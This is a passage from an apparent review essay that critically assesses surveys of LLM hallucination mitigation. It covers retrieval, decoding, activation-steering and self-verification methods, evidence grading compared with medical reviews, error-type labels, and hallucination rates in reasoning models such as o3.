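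The results also suggest limits to the advice to combine detectors. Three of Agnimo and colleagues' best measures work in different ways but ranked answers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.78, so combining them would probably add little. Combining an uncertainty measure with retrieved evidence is more promising, because evidence can expose a confident error, but Agnimo and colleagues did not test combinations. Average scores also do not show which detector suits which kind of error. Kim and colleagues examined this question by re-testing detectors on separate error types.

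## Surveys of mitigation and how they grade evidence

The main surveys of hallucination mitigation classify remedies in detail but do much less to assess the evidence for each. A developer choosing among dozens of remedies needs both, because most papers that introduce a remedy report that it works.

### Three ways to sort remedies

*A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 32 techniques and sorts them by what a developer has to change. The "prompt engineering" branch covers methods that add to what the model reads or have it revise its answers. The "developing models" branch covers changes to how a model is trained or how it picks its words. This sorting is useful to someone who only rents access to a chatbot, since they can skip most of the second branch. But some placements are odd.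 Prompt engineering includes the original form of RAG, even though it involves training the retriever and the language model together. TWEAK appears under supervised fine-tuning, although it re-ranks possible continuations without retraining the text generator.

Huang and colleagues tie each remedy to a cause in their three-stage account, which explains why the remedy should work. For faults in the data, they list filtering, model editing and retrieval; for faults in training, new architectures and objectives and ways to reduce sycophancy; and for faults at inference, changes to decoding. These links are looser than they look, since retrieval leaves the training data unchanged and would help just as much if the data had contained a fact that the model failed to learn.

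Lamba and colleagues separate prevention, which makes hallucinations less likely to arise, from mitigation, which corrects or contains them later. Removing false pages before training is clearly prevention and fact-checking a finished answer is clearly mitigation, but many methods fall in between. They define prevention as acting before or during a model's basic development, yet they count prompt engineering as prevention even though it works on a finished model. They also list retrieval twice, as mitigation under the name "RAG" and as prevention under "knowledge grounding", and cite the same retrieval paper for both.

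### How the main remedies work

Retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks. A system can search once before answering, search repeatedly as it writes, or write a draft first and then look for evidence against it. In the original form of RAG, the retriever gives each document *z* a probability of being relevant to the question *x*. The probability of an answer *y* is then approximately:

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

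The sum runs over the few top-ranked documents, so an answer scores well if it is probable given documents that the retriever ranks highly.

Other remedies change decoding, the step at which the model picks its next token. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes one called DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), which aims to improve factuality. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's and subtracts its scores from the final layer's. This favors tokens whose scores rise between the two layers, on the theory that factual knowledge appears mainly in the later layers. Context-aware decoding aims to improve faithfulness. It compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied document and amplifies the difference. This helps the model follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, but presumably also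 makes it more likely to repeat the document's errors, such as a misprinted birthday.

Inference-Time Intervention changes the model's internal activity as it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a simple classifier on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, using questions from TruthfulQA. They selected the 48 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. For each head they found the direction θ that leads from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. While the model writes, they add this amount to the head's output:

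α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength, which was 15 in the main test. The classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and Li and colleagues argue from this gap that models often "know" an answer they do not give. The gap overstates the classifiers' advantage, because they would be right half the time by guessing.

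In self-checking, the model reviews its own draft without outside help. Fine-tuning to abstain teaches the model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. In R-Tuning, developers ask the model each question in a training set once and compare its reply with the right answer. They add a refusal to the examples it got wrong, then fine-tune it on the whole set. Because the model gets only one attempt at each question, a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

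Of these three reviews, only the one by Tonmoy and colleagues lists abstention training as a separate remedy. Huang and colleagues say only that little research addresses the mismatch between what models know and what their training examples require, then discuss sycophancy.

### How medical reviews report and grade evidence

*Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) calls the work of Tonmoy and colleagues a "systematic survey" and builds on its taxonomy to examine how effective current remedies are. Tonmoy and colleagues claim only to offer a systematic taxonomy. In medicine, reviewers conducting a systematic review search named databases with stated terms, apply stated rules for including studies, and account for the studies they exclude.

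PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a widely used guideline for reporting such reviews. It has a checklist and a flow diagram, which shows how many records the search found, how many remained after each step and why the reviewers excluded the rest. This lets readers check how the reviewers chose their studies, but not how good those studies are.

Many medical reviewers use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have a serious risk of bias, disagree with one another, include too few people, or tested patients or treatments unlike those in question, or if unfavorable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it for a very large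 effect. Much of this carries over to language models. A reviewer could ask whether anyone besides a method's inventors has tested it, on how many questions, and on which models.

### What the reviews report

The table shows what three of the reviews tell readers about the evidence for remedies.

| | Tonmoy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | None | None | Four databases, sample search terms, 2020 to 2025 |
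| Inclusion rules | None | None | Yes |
| Effect sizes | One score, with no baseline figure | None | A figure for most techniques |
| Baselines | Sometimes named, without figures | None | Some before-and-after figures |
| Model versions | Listed by technique | Rarely | Rarely |
| Failed replications | None | None, but one critical re-test of model editing | None |

Huang and colleagues report that when Yao and colleagues re-tested the leading editing methods, the methods generalized poorly and worked well only on one broad type of model. No other remedy in the three reviews gets a comparable independent check.

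Zhang and colleagues say they selected recent papers with novel insights, robust experimental results or reliable evaluation methods. A paper had to meet only one of these criteria, so one with a new idea and weak results would qualify. They do not describe a search or say how they judged robustness.

Tonmoy and colleagues include a long table of each technique's tasks, metrics, models, datasets and limitations. For at least 11 techniques, the limitations entry is "Details not provided". These include the original form of RAG and Inference-Time Intervention, although Li and colleagues' abstract on Inference-Time Intervention describes a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The table also appears to have at least one copying error. The row for Mind's Mirror, a method for training small models, lists the same tasks, metrics, models and datasets as the row for EVER, a different method.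 But the limitations entry for Mind's Mirror says the experiments mainly used T5-Base, a student model that is missing from the list of models.

Lamba and colleagues come closest to medical practice. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar, and give a "PRISMA-style" flow diagram:

| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial search | | 157 |
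| Screening of titles and abstracts | 45 | 112 |
| Duplicates | 7 | 105 |
| Language | 5 | 100 |
| Full text unavailable | 58 | 42 |
| Relevance and fit, judged from the full text | 12 | 30 |

Lamba and colleagues excluded more than half of the papers that passed screening because they could not get the full text. They do not explain this loss, which is surprising because so many papers in the field are free on arXiv, one of the four sources they searched. If the missing papers were mostly behind paywalls, the final set may lean toward preprints.

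The diagram also does not account for all the papers they compare. Their reference list has well over 100 entries, and two papers in their tables of remedies date from 2017, before their search period. They chose one representative paper for most techniques, so readers cannot see whether studies of the same technique agree. They say they recorded the strength of each paper's evidence, but the tables have no column for it.

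Those tables give numbers, which the other two reviews hardly do, but the numbers measure different things. The figure for adversarial training is 89.3% accuracy under attack, from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are collections of small images for testing classifiers. Lamba and colleagues warn that this result may not fully transfer to language. For dataset curation, the tables list less memorized text; for "neurosymbolic AI", a rise in expert satisfaction from 47% to 70%; and for knowledge injection, success at tasks such as writing small programs. None of these four results is a hallucination rate, and readers could not rank the techniques from that column.

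### Chain-of-Verification in two surveys

Chain-of-Verification, a self-checking method, shows how much a finding can lose on its way into a survey. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, break the method into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might include Hillary Clinton.
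2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers those questions. In the better versions it does so without seeing the draft, so that it cannot simply repeat its mistake.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers. Clinton was born in Chicago, so her name should go.

The method relies on models being better at short, direct questions than at long answers. When Llama 65B, a model Meta released in 2023, listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct. It was right about 70% of the time when it answered a separate question about each name.

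Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the method with the same model answering directly from a prompt that included a few worked examples. The table gives results for the best version of the method on each task.

| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Chain-of-Verification | Effect on correct content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata | Precision | 0.17 | 0.36 | Correct names per answer fell from 0.59 to 0.38 |
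| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Precision | 0.12 | 0.22 | Correct names per answer fell from 0.55 to 0.52 |
| Questions with several answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 71.4 | Total facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3 |

The method worked on all four tasks, but on the Wikidata lists it removed about a third of the correct names along with most of the wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss of correct names relatively small. For the biographies, multiplying the scores by the number of facts suggests that supported facts per biography fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

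Tonmoy and colleagues list the four steps and write that the method "decreases hallucinations across tasks". Their table names Llama 65B and mentions the extra computation. They leave out the baseline, the size of the gain and the loss of correct answers. The only metric they list is precision, which does not reflect that loss. The table's list of datasets also omits the Wikidata questions and the biographies, though their text mentions both.

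Huang and colleagues describe the method without naming a model, a task or a result. They say that the model "systematically answers" its questions, but not that it should do so without seeing the draft. In the original tests, hiding the draft raised the FActScore from 60.8 to 63.7, and adding an explicit check for contradictions between draft and answers raised it to 71.4. Huang and colleagues are more cautious than Tonmoy and colleagues, however, warning that models may be unreliable at correcting themselves and that such methods are slow.

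A survey of hundreds of papers cannot reproduce every results table, but one more sentence could have reported that, on 56 list questions, the method doubled the precision of Llama 65B and removed about a third of its correct names. Readers would then know that the test was small, that the model is now old, and that the method suits someone who minds a wrong name more than a missing one. Under rules like GRADE's, this would probably count as low-certainty evidence for a model released in 2026, because the method's inventors tested one old model, partly on very small sets of questions.

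The method is also limited by what the model knows, whatever prompt is used. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data the model may confirm its own wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. A model that consistently answers that Edison invented the light bulb would pass its own check. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding retrieval to the third step.

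### A gain without its baseline

A number is not enough if the comparison behind it is missing. For "intervention", Lamba and colleagues report a gain of 32.6 points on TruthfulQA and 22.5 points for Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. These figures match the results of Li and colleagues, but the row cites a different paper, on the fact-checking system Self-Checker.

The 32.6 points are the gain for Alpaca, another model based on LLaMA, which the row does not name. It is the largest gain in the original paper. The score behind it multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment". For LLaMA-7B itself, Li and colleagues compared several methods that each used 5% of the benchmark's questions:

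| Method | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Worked examples and intervention together | 51.4% |

Putting examples in the prompt, which needs no access to the model's internals, beat the intervention by six points. Neither Lamba and colleagues nor Tonmoy and colleagues mentions this. Lamba and colleagues also list three other benchmarks in the row without giving their results. The gains on those benchmarks were much smaller, at 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and about 4.5 on MMLU. They do record the trade-off with helpfulness. For Vicuna, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

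### Retrieval and its limits

Reviews recommend retrieval more readily than any other remedy. Tonmoy and colleagues write that it "effectively mitigates" hallucination and makes answers current and verifiable. Huang and colleagues go further at first, saying that it can fill gaps in a model's knowledge "without affecting the performance" of the model. They qualify this at the end of the same section, where they note that irrelevant documents can introduce errors and lower overall performance. They then devote a separate chapter to hallucination in systems that use retrieval.

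The chapter's examples show how a search can make an answer worse. A user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, which the model should know. The system searches anyway, finds a passage about high altitudes and answers 95°C. Another user asks for the fastest mile run on a track, and the system reports a car's time of 32 seconds. A third asks where the discoverer of penicillin went to university. The search finds a page on Alexander Fleming's work that doesn't mention a university, and the model invents an answer.

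These failures have different remedies. A system can address the first by searching only when it needs to. Huang and colleagues describe work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that models remember popular subjects better and proposed searching only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold. Software can address the second by rewriting an ambiguous question before searching, and the third by splitting the question in two, asking first who discovered penicillin and then where that person studied.

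Retrieval can also return bad sources. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that search software tends to favor text written by language models over text written by people. As more machine-written text reaches the web, a model may retrieve another model's hallucination. The way software splits documents into passages also matters, since a long passage may distract the model and a short one may lack context.

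Huang and colleagues thus qualify their own advice to use retrieval, which helps when the model lacks the fact, the search finds a relevant and reliable passage, and the model uses it properly. The biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues is consistent with the first condition. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts and worse on more common ones, though the two systems also used different models. Huang and colleagues do not say how often each condition fails, so a developer cannot tell from their survey whether retrieval is worthwhile for a particular use.

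### Comparing and combining remedies

Only a test of several remedies on the same models and questions can show which works best, but the reviews mostly rely on papers that each introduce a single method. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* considers Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and RAG together, although it mainly examines whether reducing hallucination makes models less creative, rather than which remedy prevents the most errors or suits a particular type of error. The effect on creativity matters because a remedy that makes a model more cautious about facts might also make it worse at suggesting research ideas.

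Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single approach eliminates hallucination, and that the most promising remedies combine prompting or reasoning methods with retrieval and changes to the model. The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The second is plausible where the methods do different jobs, as when retrieval supplies a fact that self-checking could not. But combining methods can add less than the sum of their separate gains. In the LLaMA-7B test, the intervention alone added 13 points and worked examples alone added 19, but together they added only about 21. Someone who already used worked examples would therefore gain about two points from the intervention, far less than the 32.6 in the survey's table.

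## Whether error categories predict which methods work

Sorting errors into types helps a developer choose a method only if some remedy or detector works better on one type than on another. The 2022 and 2023 surveys proposed their types without testing this. Kim and colleagues ran the most extensive test in October 2026, but they used different types. They sorted errors by whether the model can answer the same question correctly when asked another way, rather than by what the error conflicts with.

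### How the labels work

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the reply expresses no doubt. They start with a question whose answer is known. If the model gets it wrong, they ask again with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings, none of which may add a hint. The question then gets one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one of these attempts produces the right answer.
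- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt produces the right answer, but the model declines or voices doubt at least once.
- Confabulation: every answer is wrong, and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

An example from *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rule works. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the national animal of Greenland, a question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. It correctly answered "Polar bear" with an ordinary prompt, but "Arctic fox" with a prompt that told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". If the second prompt is treated as the original, the error is a semantic illusion, because another prompt recovers the right answer. If every other prompt had also produced a wrong animal, the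 error would be a confabulation. If even one had produced "I don't know" and the rest wrong animals, it would be expressed uncertainty. If the ordinary prompt is treated as the original, there is no error to label.

The rule labels questions rather than replies, so it fits the definition of hallucination poorly. If the model answers "I don't know" to the original prompt but gets one rewording right, the label is semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although the original reply made no false claim.

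### Remedies and detectors by error type

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labeled the questions using 30 rewordings, three instructions and five decoding settings. Labels from about ten rewordings were fairly stable, agreeing with the labels from all 30 at a kappa of roughly 0.8. They gave the methods only the original wording of each question.

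They also labeled the questions again after adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". Without it, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With it, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions were 64%. So the model would admit ignorance, if invited to, on most of the questions where it had confabulated.

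The table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty.

| Measure | "I don't know" invited? | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | No | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed | Yes | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Mean hallucination score | No | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean hallucination score | Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
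| Flagged errors corrected | No | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected | Yes | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

These methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and hardly any of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20%, but even they corrected more semantic illusions.

The detection results are weaker. Without the invitation, the seven methods missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. The 50.4% miss rate with the invitation applies to only 4% of the errors. Miss rates also varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points.

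It is less clear that the label helps a developer choose a remedy. Kim and colleagues compare methods that act while the model writes, methods that act afterwards and methods that add outside knowledge. Of these three groups, the last corrected the most errors of both kinds, so the label would change the choice only for a developer who wanted to avoid adding outside knowledge. The exception is a group of two methods that account for how answers vary with the prompt, which corrected the most semantic illusions of any group but almost no confabulations. However, according to its title, one of them (SECA) is an attack for provoking hallucinations, and two methods are too few to support a general rule.

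The result may also be circular, since the label already records whether a change of prompt can fix the error. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers only part of the objection, because the labeling also involved testing different decoding settings. A method that changes decoding should therefore be expected to do better on semantic illusions. More generally, if a model is close to giving the right answer, almost any disturbance may lead it to that answer.

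### Lucky answers and the choice of rewordings

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one of the question's 30 rewordings correctly, and most semantic illusions are close to that minimum. For the median question with this label, Gemma answered about five rewordings correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%).

Some of those answers may be lucky guesses. A model that picked among four Arctic animals with equal probability would name the polar bear at least once in ten independent attempts about 94% of the time. A model guessing a birthday at random would be right at least once in ten attempts about 3% of the time. The two errors would usually get different labels, although the model is guessing in both cases. Kim and colleagues show that their rewordings do not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints in the rewordings but does not rule out lucky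 guesses.

More attempts make a lucky correct answer more likely. The full set of rewordings, instructions and decoding settings gives a model 450 tries at each question, and 450 independent guesses at a birthday would include the right date about 71% of the time. The true figure is lower because real guesses repeat, but they also vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday show. A better rule would require more right answers than guessing would produce.

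Too few attempts cause the opposite mistake. If a model gets four of 30 rewordings right, a random ten of them will contain no right answer about 18% of the time, and the error will look like a confabulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that extra rewordings can change an error's category from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse. They therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach.

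The labels also require an answer key. Someone who sees 30 replies, four of them right, cannot tell which four without knowing the answer, so a user cannot necessarily recover from a "recoverable" error. Kim and colleagues recommend trying rewordings before adding outside knowledge, which is sensible for a developer with a test set but gives no way to classify errors in a conversation with a user. Their questions have short answers and no supplied document, so the results don't cover errors such as a changed date in a summary, and a biography would first have to be turned into many separate questions.

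### Whether detectors mostly find expressed uncertainty

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that detectors often measure the wrong thing doesn't follow from the results. They base it on the fact that detectors give their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which the paper doesn't define as hallucination.

A question can be labeled "expressed uncertainty" even if the model originally answered it with a confident falsehood, as long as the model expressed doubt under some other condition. When the labeling included the invitation to say "I don't know", expressed uncertainty rose from 2% of errors to 32%. Nearly all of the added questions must have previously been labeled confabulations, so the model's original replies to them were wrong and expressed no doubt. The detectors received the original question without the invitation. A detector that flagged one of these replies seems to have succeeded,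 because it found a confident error on a question where there was some reason for doubt. The comparison is fairer without the invitation, but it then uses only 2% of the errors.

### The audit and the poll

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, to find out how other researchers treat uncertainty. Thirty-five percent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

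Some of the audit's classifications are doubtful. It lists *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error as hallucination, although Bang and colleagues wrote it partly to separate the two. Kim and colleagues also criticize 11% of the 91 papers for concluding that a model needs new knowledge without first checking whether a rewording would help. That 11% includes benchmarks such as *HalluLens*, which measure errors and don't try to correct them.

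In a poll of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen considered it important whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has, and 18 said the same about whether an error comes from training data or arises while the model generates text. About half or fewer chose sensitivity to the prompt, which is what the new labels measure. The poll is small, and authors who volunteer may care more about definitions than most.

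*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) also proposes to count only confident errors as hallucinations. With that definition alone, a model could bring its hallucination rate to zero by adding "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, so the paper asks that each hedge match the model's actual uncertainty about that answer. Kim and colleagues' labels have no such requirement.

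### Tests based on what the model knows

Other experiments support the idea that which remedy works depends on whether the model knows the fact. Simhi and colleagues asked three models each question six times. They treated six right answers as knowledge and six wrong ones as ignorance, and set aside the few questions in between. This test is much stricter than accepting one right answer. They then looked for known facts that the models got wrong under other prompts, such as the one about Greenland.

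To correct the errors, they shifted the models' internal activity, much as Inference-Time Intervention does. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only about 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The comparison is not perfectly even, because they computed a separate shift for each kind of error, but the difference held for all three models and all four kinds of prompt.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a different test for stored facts. They gave 13 models Wikipedia passages that stopped just before a fact and checked whether the models could supply it. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact, using two wordings. They also asked in both directions, because a model may be able to state a fact in only one, as in the Tom Cruise example.

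In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not stored. Whether a fact was stored therefore predicted whether this remedy would work. Errors on some of these stored facts would count as confabulations under the rule of Kim and colleagues, because rewording a question does not reverse its direction or supply the surrounding passage.

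Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. They compared overall performance on two styles of wording, which can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the large share of semantic illusions.

How well a detector works can depend on whether the model repeats the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.52, close to chance, on the repeated ones. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, so it is bound to miss repeated errors. But a classifier trained on the model's activations also did worse on them,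 with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.93 on the varying errors.

When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore added to the detector a classifier that reads a second model's activations, which raised its score from 0.79 to 0.85.

### Tests of the older types

There is less evidence that the surveys' own types predict which methods work. *The Map of Misbelief* tested detectors on intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, using six open models. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations but did poorly on intrinsic ones. Attention-based methods, which measure how much a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes, did better on intrinsic hallucinations. On passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy scored 0.47 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while a method that measures attention to the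 input scored 0.72.

However, the two types came from different datasets, so the difference may not be due to type. Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors changes greatly between datasets, even for the same model. The attention methods were also tuned on the benchmarks used for the comparison. Attention to the previous token alone scored 0.71 on the contradictory passages, which casts doubt on the explanation that attention to the input is what reveals intrinsic errors.

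The closest test of whether error categories predict which remedies work concerns factuality and faithfulness. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Pengbo Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared remedies on both. They measured factuality with TruthfulQA and faithfulness with a test of how well a model understands the relations between events in a passage. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. TruthX edits a model's activations to make it more truthful, and SPACE is the team's own method.

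| Method | Faithfulness score | TruthfulQA (truthful × informative) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.4 | 57.6 |
| TruthX | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 14.8 | 59.9 |
| DoLa | 15.9 | 59.2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 20.0 | 54.2 |
| SPACE | 26.1 | 67.1 |

The three established methods for factuality raised the TruthfulQA score and lowered the faithfulness score, while context-aware decoding did the reverse. DoLa and context-aware decoding showed the same pattern on two other models. This is the best evidence that distinguishing factuality errors from faithfulness errors can help in choosing a method.

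The scores overstate the conflict, though. Context-aware decoding made Llama's answers slightly more truthful (69.0% against 66.9%), and its combined score fell because fewer answers were informative. The faithfulness score multiplies three components, and TruthX's drop comes almost entirely from one of them, robustness to counterfactual questions. A model could also do badly on a test of how events are related and still write summaries that keep to the article.

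SPACE improved both scores on all three models after training on a fifth of the data. Pengbo Wang and colleagues argue that the two types of hallucination share part of a model's internal activity, so one edit can reduce both. If they are right, developers would have less need to distinguish the two types. Their mathematical proof of this overlap adds no evidence beyond the experiment, because it presupposes an overlap by assuming that any blend of a "factual" and a "faithful" state is both factual and faithful.

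None of these experiments labels individual errors with a survey's types and then tests several remedies on each type. RAGTruth would be a reasonable place to start, since it marks both contradictions and unsupported additions in answers to the same prompts. Researchers could apply retrieval, context-aware decoding and self-checking to all the prompts and see whether the best remedy differs between the two types.

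## Reasoning models and the expectations of earlier surveys

When Huang and colleagues posted their survey in November 2023, "chain of thought" meant prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answered. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to produce long chains of thought by default. According to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of long reasoning first. They then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics, logic or coding and rewards the right ones. The early surveys' account of training ends with learning from human preferences and does not cover this last step.

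### What the surveys expected

Huang and colleagues called chain-of-thought prompting the most direct way to help a model recall what it knows. *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination in Large Language, Image, Video and Audio* (2024) proposed it to improve both detection and mitigation. Zhang and colleagues also listed it as a remedy, but warned that the reasoning steps could themselves be hallucinated. Another early survey, *Cognitive Mirage* (2023), proposed linking models more closely to external knowledge bases.

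The preprint by Huang and colleagues ended with six unsolved problems: long answers, retrieval, images, self-correction, knowledge boundaries, and the balance between creativity and truth. The revised version gives retrieval its own chapter and keeps only images and knowledge boundaries in its closing discussion.

Much of the later evidence comes from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and company reports.

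| Problem | What the early surveys expected | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Zhang and colleagues saw risks, because huge web datasets are hard to clean and fluent errors are hard to notice | Small models still know less, but a more capable model can also guess more |
| Retrieval | *Cognitive Mirage* expected credible systems; Huang and colleagues warned that irrelevant evidence could spoil answers | The warning held, and missing tools can also introduce errors |
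| Alignment | Huang and colleagues expected better human preference judgments to reduce sycophancy | Newer training also rewards checkable answers, with mixed effects on factual accuracy |
| Long answers | Huang and colleagues expected more hallucination as length grows | Two reasoning models hallucinated more than selected counterparts in long answers |
| Self-correction | Open | Still open, since a model can accept a valid correction and keep its wrong final answer |
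| Knowledge boundaries | Open | Still open, and some reasoning training makes calibration worse |
| Agents | Zhang and colleagues foresaw "brand-new challenges" | Agents now have their own surveys and error types |

Some evidence supports both the hope and the warning about chain of thought. In one study that Yu and colleagues review, a model recalled more facts when it reasoned more, but answered less accurately when its reasoning contained a wrong fact. The researchers did not insert the wrong facts, so hard questions may have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers. The hope that chain of thought would make hallucinations easier to detect has less support. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues whose title states that chain-of-thought prompting "obscures hallucination cues".

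### PersonQA and o3

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people, with publicly available answers. OpenAI defined accuracy as whether the model answered correctly, but defined the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated".

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
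| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but gave more correct answers. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that more research was needed to find the cause. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world.

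The system card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the accuracy and hallucination rates were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to about 100%, but o1's add up to 63%. The rates make more sense as shares of all questions. Kalai and colleagues' later SimpleQA figures for o4-mini support this reading, because they are shares of all questions and are close to OpenAI's.

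On that reading, 37% of o1's responses to the PersonQA questions were neither right nor wrong, presumably mostly abstentions, compared with 8% of o3's. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Of the questions each model attempted, o1 got about 25% wrong and o3 about 36%. More guessing therefore explains much of the increase in wrong answers, but o3's answers were also less reliable. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong one, o1 would score 31 per 100 questions and o3 would score 26.

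The comparison with o1 does not show the effect of reasoning training, because o1 is also a reasoning model. Outsiders also could not examine the PersonQA questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about the benchmark, and he doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines.

### Comparing training methods

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without giving the models any documents. They grouped the models by training method. Those trained only by fine-tuning are distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

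| Training method | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Up in all four, by 0.6 to 4.7 points | Up in all four, by 2.2 to 4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Down in two, up in one | Down in all three, by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | Down in four, up in one | Down in three, up in two |

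Yao and colleagues link the losses to two behaviors. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps rewording the same mistaken reasoning. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer does not follow from the reasoning. They also found that models trained with only one of the two methods were poorly calibrated.

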